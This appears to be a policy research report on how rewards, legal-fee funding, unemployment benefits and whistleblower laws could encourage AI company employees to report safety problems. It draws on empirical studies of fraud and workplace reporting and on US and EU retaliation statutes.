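The Government Accountability Office found in its March 2026 report that confidentiality agreements can keep people quiet even when they are unenforceable, but the size of this effect is unclear. Dahl and Knepper summarize a study by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr of changes in the law on nondisclosure agreements. When the law gave workers more freedom to speak, they rated their employers lower and mentioned bullying or harassment in a larger share of their reviews. Workers had evidently been withholding criticism, and some of them seem to learn what the law allows, since otherwise changing it would have had no effect. But posting a review takes far less courage than reporting an employer to the government, and the study did not compare people bound by an unenforceable clause with people bound by none.

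Telling employees about their options can increase reports without changing the law or paying anyone. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issues press releases about violations when the penalty exceeds a threshold. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) compared counties where a violation led to a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty was too small for one. After a release, tips about other facilities in the same industry and county rose by about 15%.

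The 554 releases in the sample produced roughly 460 extra tips, fewer than one each. Inspections rose by 14% and violations by 21%. Tips increased mainly after releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program, which makes it less likely that workers were just reacting to news of a bad accident. The increase in tips disappeared after about six months.

Heese and Leonelli also found that the effect was concentrated in states with high union membership, where workers presumably fear retaliation less. Knowing where to report may not help much if people still expect reporting to ruin them. Promises of anonymity may not reassure them either. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey of almost 4,000 employees in which 59% believed their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. New York's attorney general would probably need to repeat her invitation to AI workers and show that reports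 lead to action.

### How far this carries to AI company staff

Reducing the financial loss from dismissal would probably increase reporting at AI companies too, since their employees also fear being fired and at least some would likely respond. But the effect would almost certainly not be the same size. North Carolina's old maximum unemployment benefit of $535 a week would replace about 6% of the average Anthropic employee's non-stock compensation, and none of the equity.

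An extra $7,000 of benefits, paid only after retaliation, would lower the expected cost by $2,800 for both the researcher and the contractor in the earlier example. That is about 3% of the contractor's $99,000 expected cost but only 0.15% of the researcher's $1.915 million.

The share of the loss that a payment covers probably matters more than its dollar amount. Someone who earned $600 a week and expected to be out of work for six months would lose $15,600, and a $7,000 payment would replace 45% of that. To cover the same share of the researcher's lost earnings and equity, a fund would have to promise about $2.1 million. It would therefore be a mistake to apply Dahl and Knepper's 4% per $1,000 to a $75,000 legal bill, which would imply a change of 300%.

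The data on better-paid workers are too noisy to help. Dahl and Knepper split industries by median wage to see whether rising unemployment made victims more selective in one group than in the other. They found small effects of similar size in both groups, neither distinguishable from zero. Even workers in the better-paid half of American industries are a poor guide to people with millions of dollars in unvested shares.

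Visa holders may be an exception, because their fear of losing the job has less to do with money. Dahl and Knepper cite research by Grittner and Johnson, which found that a federal immigration enforcement program made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about poor conditions and was followed by higher injury rates. A software engineer on a work visa is in a different position from someone who fears deportation after an arrest, but both can lose the right to stay in the country, and unemployment benefits don't prevent that.

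AI safety reports also differ from most workplace complaints. A factory worker who reports a missing machine guard may be protecting themselves, and OSHA can send inspectors and enforce its rules. An AI researcher may be reporting a lawful decision that mostly endangers strangers, to an agency with no clear power to act. Lower costs might therefore lead to more reports without the additional inspections and violations found that made the workplace safety studies encouraging.

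None of these studies isolates the effect of paying legal fees. Unemployment benefits are probably the nearest comparison, because they are modest sums that people can receive without first winning a lawsuit. But an employer can put those benefits in doubt by alleging misconduct. In North Carolina, a worker fired for cause had to show that the dismissal was wrongful. A defense fund could avoid that problem by paying before anyone has decided who is right. However, a fund can influence only insiders who know it exists and trust it to pay, whereas nearly every worker has heard of unemployment insurance.

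A fund could produce better evidence by opening to different groups of employees at different times and comparing how many seek advice or make reports. A trial in a larger industry would probably give a clearer answer, because there are few frontier AI companies and disclosures are rare.

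## Whether people report more when they are paid

Unlike unemployment benefits, which reduce what people lose by reporting, a reward increases what they might gain. In the decision rule, a reward adds a·R, the chance of an award times its size, so more people should report when either increases. But a reward could also lower m, how much people value reporting, if they dislike taking money to inform on their employer. Most of the dispute about rewards is over how much they lower m.

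### Court rulings that raised the payoff

In the largest study, Dey and colleagues obtained a list of 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government. Whoever brings a successful suit usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Larger frauds produce larger awards, so the researchers could learn little by comparing large awards with small ones, and they needed a factor that raised the expected payoff in some places but not in others.

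They found it in the appeals courts. The 94 federal trial courts belong to 12 regional circuits, and each must follow the rulings of its own circuit's appeals court. Three rulings made suits more lucrative in one circuit at a time:

- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, in the West, ruled that the Justice Department could influence a settlement only if it had joined the suit, which gave the person suing more room to bargain.
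- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

Three randomly selected judges hear each appeal, so the rulings probably had little to do with local trends in fraud. Dey and colleagues compared changes in each affected district with those in unaffected districts over the same years. Settlements grew after the rulings, which confirms that the payoff had risen.

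| | Average per district and year | Change after a ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suits filed | 2.9 | up 6.9% |
| Length of the government's investigation | 409 days | up 36.5% |
| Share of suits the government joined | 18.0% | up 3.2 percentage points |
| Share of suits settled | 18.5% | up 3.0 percentage points |

The increase in suits is small, at about one extra suit per district every four years, and uncertain, with a margin of error of almost 7 points. A second statistical method gave an increase of about 11%.

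The Justice Department also dismissed fewer suits quickly and joined a larger share of them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rewards mainly attracted false or trivial reports. However, the 1994 ruling also gave the department a new reason to join suits, because joining became the only way to stop a bad settlement. Companies facing larger penalties may also have settled more readily, whatever the merits. To check whether the department had simply become more active, Dey and colleagues looked at the suits it brought on its own and found significantly smaller effects. That check can't rule out a change in which private suits the department chose to join. The study is therefore good evidence that rewards didn't cause a flood of worthless claims, but weaker evidence that the average suit improved.

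Most suits still fail, since fewer than 30% end in a settlement. A reward program also needs staff who can sort good reports from bad ones, and the table doesn't include the cost of employing them.

Companies also object that rewards tempt employees to skip internal channels. The Institute for Legal Reform, an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, suggests in *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) limiting awards to 10% for people who sue without first using their employer's reporting system. Dey and colleagues found no sign that larger payoffs led employees to skip internal reporting. The share of suits that followed an internal report barely changed, plausibly by between a fall of 1.5 percentage points and a rise of 3.3. Of the employees who sued, 54% said they had complained internally first. Skipping that step isn't a sign of a weak case, since the suits of those who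 hadn't complained internally were slightly more likely to settle (31% against 25%).

This evidence omits employees whose companies fix the problem, because they have no reason to sue. But it fits the broader pattern that *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) describes, in which the vast majority of reports are internal and people generally go outside the organization only after an internal report has failed.

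### Whether awards made up for the losses

Dey and colleagues also looked at what happened to the people who sued. Of 897 employees who had first complained internally, 61% said the company ignored them and 6% said it opened an investigation. According to their lawsuits, employers fired 505 of them (56%) and did not retaliate against 275 (31%). The paper gives lower figures, 37% and about 20%, because its percentages are shares of all 1,355 answers, and one person could give several.

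These numbers overstate the risk for an ordinary insider. They come from people who thought their treatment or the fraud was bad enough to sue over, and nobody checked their accounts. They still suggest that the 40% chance of retaliation in the invented examples isn't unrealistic for someone who presses a serious complaint.

Many whistleblowers' careers recovered, judging by 89 former employees of public companies whose profiles Dey and colleagues found on a professional networking site. On average they were out of work for 1.1 years. The next job was as good or better for 52% of them and worse for 10%. Another 21% became self-employed, and the rest gave too little information to tell. About a third changed industry. These results probably overstate how well whistleblowers fared, because people whose careers went badly may be less likely to keep a public profile.

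The study's background checks covered up to 1,168 people, but its main estimate of lost income uses only 86 of them, each matched with a colleague who had held a similar job at the same company. The estimate uses the median income of each person's neighborhood in place of their actual pay, so someone who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would show no loss. By that measure, income was 7.3% lower a year after the suit and 8.6% lower over ten years, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year.

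Debt problems were also more common. Court judgments and liens, which are legal claims on a person's property, were 7.7 percentage points more likely in the first year and about 2 points more likely in later years. The study found no clear difference in bankruptcies, divorces, traffic violations or criminal records. Those records are only a crude measure of someone's social life, and they don't show whether a person became depressed or lost friends.

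Dey and colleagues conclude that awards largely offset these losses. They estimate an expected award of about $140,000, based on an 18.5% chance of settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share for the whistleblower. Losing $6,500 a year for ten years costs $65,000. An employment gap of 1.1 years would add about $80,000, assuming an income of $75,000 a year, which is roughly the neighborhood average. On these figures, the expected award roughly equals the loss before the whistleblower pays a lawyer.

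The true average award was probably much larger. The $3.8 million seems to count districts with no settlements as zeros, so multiplying it by the chance of a settlement would account for that chance twice. The suits in the sample brought in $18.3 billion, or about $3.6 million per suit filed, including those that failed. A fifth of that is roughly $710,000, though several people sometimes share one award.

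But hardly anyone receives the average. Most people who sued got nothing, and those who won waited four years on average. Most whistleblowers ended up worse off, even though awards made up for the group's combined losses. This matters when choosing between a reward program and a defense fund, because people whose cases fail get no reward to help with living expenses.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

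Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who first exposed each one. They read about 800 news articles per case. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which is the federal regulator of financial markets, 7%.

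In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees there are much more likely to be able to bring a qui tam suit. Dyck and colleagues take the gap as evidence that money motivates people to report fraud. The gap remained after they accounted for healthcare's heavy regulation and the possibility that its companies have fewer layers of management. Weak cases were also less common in healthcare, which is further evidence against the fear that rewards encourage false reports.

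A comparison between industries can't settle whether rewards lead more people to report. People who work in healthcare may be more alarmed by misconduct because patients can get hurt, and the paper looks closely at only 27 cases in which an employee exposed the fraud. Ten of those employees concealed their identity. Of the other 17, 14 said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Three settled qui tam suits brought awards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. The invented researcher would need an award on that scale, but these came from some of the largest frauds of the period.

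Dyck and colleagues also looked for an effect of the whistleblower protections that Congress passed in 2002 and found none. They had only about two years of data from after the change, so this is weak evidence that protection fails. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that legal protection alone would have produced the healthcare result.

Whistleblowers also seem to help the government after a case begins. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, found that penalties were higher and executives' prison sentences longer when an employee had blown the whistle. An earlier draft covered more than 1,000 cases, 145 of them with a whistleblower. In that draft, penalties were $77 million higher for companies and prison sentences were 22 months longer, according to JD Supra. These differences may arise because employees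 are more likely to speak up about the worst frauds. Whistleblowers' information is probably valuable to prosecutors, but the paper did not set out to test rewards and does not show that paying for information produces more of it.

Rewards might also prevent some frauds. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, who studied companies subject to state versions of the False Claims Act and concluded that the incentives in these laws can help deter fraud. Dey and colleagues cite a 2017 working paper by Wiedman and Zhu among the evidence that whistleblowing deters misreporting. That paper covers the SEC's program of rewards for tips, which the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, created in 2010. Deterrence would be the greatest benefit of a reward program but is also the hardest to measure, because researchers see only the frauds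 that somebody discovers.

### Rewards in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) assigned 471 students to small firms or to a group playing the public. A firm's manager could break a rule to double a fund shared with two employees, but doing so cost each of six members of the public $1. Each employee said in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the rule. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the versions, employees who reported also received a $5 reward, leaving them $2.50 ahead.

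Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face, and whether the public knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money. The table shows the share of employees willing to report.

| | No reward | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public unaware of its loss, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
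| Public aware of its loss, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

The reward at least tripled reporting in three of the four situations. It also didn't make whistleblowers look greedy. When members of the public knew about their loss, 63% sent a smiling face to paid whistleblowers and 39% sent one to unpaid whistleblowers, though that difference could be due to chance.

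The exception is the third row, where the reward made no difference. Butler and colleagues speculate that employees feel a stronger moral reason to report when the victims know they have been hurt, and that money displaces this moral reason. This result is weak evidence because each cell had only about 26 employees. Still, a confidential report to a regulator about a danger the public already feels seems closest to that row.

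Other experiments found similar results. Butler and colleagues describe one by Schmolke and Utikal in which even modest rewards increased reporting. They also describe one by Breuer on tax evasion, in which rewards had a strong positive effect and there was little sign that money displaced other motives. In a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu, rewards combined with amnesty strongly deterred one-off bribes but had a limited effect when the same firm and official dealt with each other repeatedly.

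The stakes in these games are a few dollars and no participant risks a career, so the games can show that people respond to a reward when reporting costs little, but not how large the reward must be when reporting could cost $2 million. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) reviews games as one of four research methods, along with hypothetical scenarios, people's recollections and staged situations.

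### Whether pay crowds out conscience

Psychologists and economists call it crowding out when a payment weakens a person's other reasons to act. In the decision rule, reporting falls if the payment lowers m by more than it raises a·R.

This seems to have happened in a field experiment at Afghanistan's Ministry of Education, described in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*. The researcher asked employees to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance and offered some of them money for reporting an absence. Some employees also heard examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face, while others were guaranteed that the government would never see their reports.

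| | No reward | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports could lead to penalties | 15% | 10% |
| Reports would not reach the government | 6% | 12% |

The reward doubled reporting when a report could hurt nobody, but reduced it by a third when colleagues might suffer. *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* attributes the difference to a moral aversion to taking money for harming others. This is the strongest evidence for crowding out discussed here, because real employees were making decisions about people they worked with.

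AI company insiders may be in a different position because many would be reporting a decision by executives rather than by a close colleague. Bergemann and Aven used a survey of 42,020 federal employees and a separate experiment to study how loyalty affects reporting. People in close-knit groups were less willing to report a member of their group but more willing to report someone outside it. This suggests that crowding out is a bigger risk when a safety researcher would be reporting their own team. It could also be a risk when a report would reduce the value of everyone's shares, since the person reporting would collect a reward while their friends lost money.

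A reward that someone can't get may also discourage them from reporting. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* reports an experiment in which financial incentives discouraged whistleblowing in certain contexts. ASIS's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) notes that some programs pay only above a minimum amount. The tax authority's program, for example, requires at least $2 million in dispute. Someone with a smaller case might take the threshold to mean that the government doesn't care about it. If so, a program that paid for reports of AI fraud but not for reports of AI dangers could make the dangers seem less important to report.

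People who have won rewards for reporting rarely say they did it for the money. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 whistleblowers from 17 federal cases against drug companies. All 26 said the award had not motivated them to join the suit. Eleven cited their integrity, seven public safety, seven justice and five a fear of being blamed, and some gave more than one reason. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies, 18 first tried to fix the problem internally.

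These answers may understate the role of money, because few people would tell a medical researcher that they sued for the money. Even if the answers are honest, rewards could have mattered. Only six of the 26 had set out to bring a qui tam suit. Others learned of the option after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after family or friends encouraged them to sue. A possible award gives a lawyer a reason to take such a case for a contingency fee. Larger awards could therefore lead to more suits by attracting lawyers, even if whistleblowers cared only about conscience. This would reconcile the interviews with the court data, though neither study tested it.

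The harm also looks worse in the interviews than in the public records. Thirteen people reported stress-related health problems, and six reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. At least eight described their financial losses as devastating. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the industry. One person spent about 30 hours a week on the case in its first few years, and the cases took 4.9 years on average.

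All 26 people Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed received money, with a median of $3 million after fees and tax. Most thought it was small compared with the time they spent and the damage to their careers, but 22 still felt that what they had done was important. The interviews covered only people whose cases succeeded, and those who lost presumably had a worse experience.

### Waiting for a larger award

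If an award is a share of the damage, a whistleblower might gain by letting the damage grow. Suppose the government would recover $10 million today and another $500,000 for each month the fraud continues. With a 20% share, waiting a month would raise the award from $2 million to $2.1 million.

The False Claims Act discourages waiting by barring a suit that repeats an earlier one. In the example, waiting a month would lose money if the chance of somebody else suing first were more than about 5%. The law also bars claims that have already become public. These rules work best when many people know about the fraud, and they give engineers little reason to hurry if only two of them have seen a test result.

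None of the main studies measured how long people waited to report a fraud after discovering it. Kesselheim's interviews offer some reassurance that people don't delay to increase their award, since those who complained to their bosses gave the company a chance to stop the fraud and shrink the award. But the interviewees had won their cases and were describing their own conduct, so their accounts are not the best evidence.

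### Britain's change of direction

Doubts about rewards have had more influence in Britain than in the United States. In 2014 two financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, advised Parliament against paying whistleblowers. Butler and colleagues report that the regulators argued there was no empirical evidence that incentives increase the number or quality of disclosures, a claim they call incorrect.

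The regulators overlooked the study by Dyck and colleagues, published in its final form in 2010. Their caution was still defensible, because that study compared industries and relied on a few dozen employees. The study by Dey and colleagues, which measured both the number of suits and several signs of their quality, did not appear until seven years after the regulators gave their advice.

Official interest has grown since then. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office funded the research program that produced *The Inside Track* (2024), a report on the role of financial rewards in fighting economic crime. Britain's tax authority introduced a scheme in late 2025 that pays informants a share of the tax it recovers in large cases. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (Lockhart, 2025) notes that many countries now have reward programs, covering offenses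 such as tax evasion, foreign bribery, securities fraud, money laundering and breaches of sanctions.

### From fraud to AI safety

Every offense on Lockhart's list breaks a law, and most involve money a government can recover or a penalty it can impose. Nearly all the field evidence on rewards also concerns offenses of this kind. When an AI company has done something dangerous but legal, a is normally zero, so raising R has no effect.

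The drug cases are the most similar to a safety report. In one, the whistleblower's allegations included that Cell Therapeutics had suppressed data about a dangerous side effect of its cancer drug. The False Claims Act applied because the company had allegedly caused the government to pay for improper prescriptions, and the case settled for $11 million. Another case, about inflated prices for the drug Lupron, settled for $875 million. The amounts depended largely on what the government had paid, and little, if at all, on the danger to patients. An AI company that sold a dangerous model mostly to private customers might owe the government very little.

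Even where awards are available, the usual sums would influence some AI company employees much more than others. The median award among Kesselheim's interviewees was $3 million. To offset an expected cost of $99,000, the hypothetical contractor would need just over a 3% chance of receiving that amount. The researcher, whose expected cost is $1.915 million, would need a 64% chance. Existing rewards might therefore lead more contractors, junior staff and former employees to report, but have little effect on those with the most equity at risk.

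Reports about AI safety are also harder to check than reports about billing. The Justice Department can compare a billing claim with a company's records, but a warning that a model might help someone build a weapon could be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. None of these studies shows how many such warnings a reward would attract or how well officials would judge them.

Perhaps the biggest difference between False Claims Act cases and AI safety reports is timing. People who sued under the Act were mostly reporting money the government had already lost, but an AI safety report is most useful before anyone gets hurt, when there are no damages to share with the person who reported the problem.

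## Paying for a retaliation lawsuit

A successful retaliation claim gives back some of W and E, and often the legal fees, F, but it doesn't add a reward to the decision rule. To win, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the loss.

### From legal advice to a verdict

Employees make many of the choices that decide a retaliation claim before they report anything. Even getting legal advice can be risky, because the lawyer needs to see some evidence, which may include trade secrets. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, federal law gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, but only for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An engineer who suspects a violation can therefore show a lawyer the evidence. An engineer worried about a danger that breaks no law has less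 protection, and may want to start by describing the problem without revealing secrets.

A dated email that names the danger and the law it may break is much better evidence for a later retaliation claim than a remark in a meeting, which the employer can say it didn't understand.

If the employer then fires the person, it may offer severance pay in exchange for a promise not to sue. Accepting normally ends the claim, so having a lawyer is especially important at this point. An employee who refuses still has to look for work, because courts reduce compensation for lost pay by what the person earned, or could reasonably have earned, after being fired.

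The lawyer next chooses a law to sue under, which largely determines where the case goes. A Californian can usually go straight to state court, unless the employment contract requires arbitration. Someone using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, must first complain to OSHA, which investigates retaliation as well as workplace hazards. The deadline is 180 days after the retaliation. If the Labor Department, OSHA's parent, hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can move the case to federal court. Forced arbitration clauses don't apply to Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims.

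Complaining to an agency costs little but can take a long time. In early 2020 OSHA took an average of 279 days to close a whistleblower investigation, according to the Labor Department's inspector general. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer case, that of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing. OSHA investigated his complaint for nearly four years. Three years after that, he began testifying under oath, but he died by suicide before he had finished.

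In court, lawyers spend much of their time on discovery, when the two sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses. This is often the employee's first chance to read what managers wrote about the dismissal. The employer then usually asks the judge to reject the claim without a trial. If the judge refuses, a settlement becomes likely, since a trial would be expensive and neither side can be sure what the jury will decide. Only a few percent of employment suits reach a trial, which in federal court typically happens around three years after filing. By then each side may have spent several hundred thousand dollars on lawyers.

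In annual figures from around 2020, OSHA formally upheld about 2% of complaints across all the whistleblower laws it enforces, and roughly another fifth ended in a settlement. The 2% figure understates employees' chances, because employers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) says agencies should ideally publish how much whistleblowers recover as well as how many cases succeed. A lawyer or defense fund could use those figures to judge which claims are worth paying for.

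Early claims under Sarbanes-Oxley also rarely succeeded. Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that employees won 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided in the law's first three years and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2010 the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress closed that loophole in 2010 and doubled the filing deadline from 90 to 180 days. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that employees don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to its decision. Moberly's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a claim would fare today.

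### How a contingency lawyer decides

A lawyer who takes a case for a contingency fee is making an investment, and the expected profit is roughly

p·s·D − h·c − (1 − p)·x

where:

- p is the chance of winning, including by settlement;
- s is the lawyer's share of the winnings;
- D is the amount the client would win;
- h is the number of hours the case will probably take;
- c is what an hour of the lawyer's time costs, including other work turned down;
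- x is the money the lawyer advances for experts, transcripts and filing fees, which comes back only if the client wins.

Suppose the lawyer puts the chance of winning at 40% and would take 40% of the winnings. The case needs 600 hours at $400 an hour, plus $60,000 in expenses that the lawyer loses if the case fails. The lawyer's expected cost is then $276,000, which is $240,000 of time plus $36,000 of expenses (60% of $60,000). The table applies this calculation to the researcher and the contractor from the earlier example.

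| | Amount won (D) | Lawyer's fee after a win | Lawyer's expected profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractor, lost earnings | $60,000 | $24,000 | −$266,000 |
| Researcher, lost earnings only | $600,000 | $240,000 | −$180,000 |
| Researcher, doubled lost earnings | $1.2 million | $480,000 | −$84,000 |
| Researcher, lost earnings and equity | $4.6 million | $1.84 million | +$460,000 |

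On these assumptions, the lawyer breaks even when the client stands to win about $1.7 million. Even if the client were certain to win, the lawyer would need $600,000 of damages to cover the hours worked. The contractor could not find a lawyer on these terms.

The researcher's case is attractive to a lawyer only if the court counts the lost equity as damages. Gitau and colleagues say a court probably would count vested shares, but that the case law on unvested equity is thin and contested. Courts have called such losses speculative, and one recently held that stock options are not wages. A lawyer who saw an even chance of recovering the equity would expect a profit of $140,000 and might still take the case. At a one-in-four chance, the lawyer would expect to lose $20,000.

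Someone who gives an important warning can therefore have trouble finding a lawyer. For example, an engineer might report that a model could help somebody start an epidemic, lose their job the next day and start a better-paid one two weeks later. The warning may benefit the public greatly, but the engineer has lost only two weeks' salary. A jury might add something for emotional distress, though a lawyer can't count on it. A colleague with a weaker concern and $4 million of canceled shares would find a lawyer more easily.

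At a market rate of $700 an hour, an employee who had to pay for all 600 hours of a case like this would owe $420,000. The $75,000 of legal fees in the earlier example would pay for about 107 hours, which might cover advice, a complaint and a round of negotiation.

### Fee-shifting, doubled pay and outside investors

Fee-shifting would make it easier for the contractor to find a lawyer. Suppose that if the contractor wins, the court orders the employer to pay for 600 hours of the lawyer's time at $700 an hour, or $420,000. The lawyer would now break even with a 62.5% chance of winning. With a 40% chance, the lawyer would still expect to lose $108,000, so it would remain hard to find a lawyer for an uncertain case. A grant from a legal-defense fund could cover that expected loss.

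California courts may raise a fee award to compensate a lawyer for the risk of earning nothing, which federal courts generally can't do under federal fee-shifting laws. If a California court multiplied the award by 1.5, the lawyer would collect $630,000 after a win and would break even with a 43% chance of winning. Ganz and Koch also note that under California's rule, an employee whose retaliation claim fails doesn't have to pay the employer's lawyers.

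However, courts award legal fees only after a win, and most successful cases settle. An employer could offer the contractor $50,000 before the lawyer has done much work. After a 40% fee, the contractor would keep $30,000, half of what they lost, and might reasonably accept.

Some laws double back pay, the pay lost between dismissal and judgment. Doubling makes up for some of the risk of losing, but it does little for people who quickly found another job. For the researcher, doubling $600,000 of lost earnings isn't enough to make a case with a 40% chance of winning profitable for a lawyer. Combined with fee-shifting, it lowers the chance of winning a lawyer needs to break even from 62.5% to about 56%, if the lawyer may take whichever fee is larger. Doubling the equity too would raise the possible award to $9.2 million, and many lawyers would want the case.

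A litigation funder is an investor who pays for a case, or for the plaintiff's living costs, in return for part of the winnings. The plaintiff normally owes nothing if the case fails. Suppose the researcher took a $200,000 advance and agreed to repay three times that amount after a win. From an award of $4.6 million, the lawyer would take $1.84 million and the funder $600,000, leaving the researcher $2.16 million. The advance is expensive, but it could keep the researcher from accepting a poor settlement offer in the first year to cover living costs.

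Litigation funders evaluate a case the same way a contingency lawyer does, so they are unlikely to fund one that a lawyer has turned down for being too small. They are mainly useful to people with large claims and little cash, such as many AI company employees whose wealth is in unvested or unsellable shares.

### Which laws cover AI company staff

No single American law covers every safety report from an AI company. The table summarizes the main options.

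| Law | What the report must concern | Who must receive it | What a winner can get | Usual deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | A government body, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the problem | Lost pay, other damages, lawyers' fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 | 3 years to sue |
| California SB 53 | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority | Damages, lawyers' fees and early court orders | Varies with the claim |
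| New York Labor Law 740 | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Lost pay, lawyers' fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 and, for willful retaliation, punitive damages | 2 years |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Suspected fraud on shareholders, certain other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses and lawyers' fees | 180 days |
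| Dodd-Frank | A suspected breach of securities law | The SEC, before the retaliation happens | Reinstatement, double back pay and lawyers' fees | 6 years |
| EU whistleblower directive | A suspected breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | The employer or an authority, and in some cases the public | Compensation under each country's law | Set by each country |

Section 1102.5 is the most important of these today because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California. It also makes retaliation easier to prove than many laws do. The employee has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Since SB 497 took effect in 2024, California courts have presumed retaliation if the employer acts against the employee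 within 90 days of the report, unless the employer rebuts this. Section 1102.5 also covers reports that employees make as part of their job, which matters to safety researchers because their job is to find problems.

Its weakness is that the employee must suspect a breach of law. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI has sued in California state court, claiming the company fired him after he repeatedly warned of safety, discriminatory bias and other risks from its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. His complaints about bias may be easier to tie to an existing law than his more general safety warnings, since many forms of discrimination are illegal.

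SB 53, California's frontier AI law, protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if the danger is catastrophic and arises in one of a few ways, such as a cyberattack or help with making biological weapons. LawAI criticized an early draft with the example of a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. Under that draft, a tester who reported the model would probably have had no protection, even if the company had lied about the test results. The final law lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 but kept a list of specific ways the danger must arise.

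SB 53's whistleblower section also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not cover an outside contractor or a salesperson who came across an alarming test result.

But SB 53 also helps indirectly. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Violating these rules is a breach of state law, so any employee in California who reports a suspected violation to a proper recipient can use section 1102.5. An insider may therefore be safer reporting that the company skipped a test it had promised to run than reporting that the model is dangerous.

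Older laws may also apply to AI safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit follows the attack on Hugging Face and relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. It doesn't concern retaliation. Still, if the state's own lawyers think poor monitoring can break these laws, an employee who reported it would have a good argument that they reasonably believed the company was breaking the law, and Section 1102.5 does not require that belief to be correct.

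New York's law is more generous here because it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger even when the employer has broken no rule. LawAI describes a similar standard in Illinois. These laws protect people who work in those states, so a researcher in San Francisco generally can't rely on them. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states whose courts recognize some claim for a dismissal that violates public policy, but courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statutory violation.

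Sarbanes-Oxley became more useful to Anthropic's staff when the company listed its shares in November 2026, because the law mainly covers companies with publicly registered securities. An Anthropic employee who reasonably believes that the company is deceiving shareholders about safety now has federal protection when reporting it to a supervisor. Under a 2014 Supreme Court decision, the law also covers some employees of a listed company's contractors. It mostly doesn't cover employees of companies that remain private.

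The listing did not turn every safety problem into a securities problem. An engineer might have a good claim if Anthropic told investors that it tests each model for a certain danger and the engineer knew it had skipped the test. But there might be no deception to report if the company had promised nothing. Wilson and colleagues make this point about a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI staff argued that the company had misled investors by breaking its public safety commitments.

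Dodd-Frank also covers private companies and provides double back pay. But in 2018 the Supreme Court held that it protects only people who reported to the SEC before the employer retaliated, so an employee who is fired after telling only a manager has no Dodd-Frank claim. Dodd-Frank also lacks Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on forced arbitration, and courts have sent some Dodd-Frank claims to private arbitrators. Separately, SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from obstructing reports to the agency.

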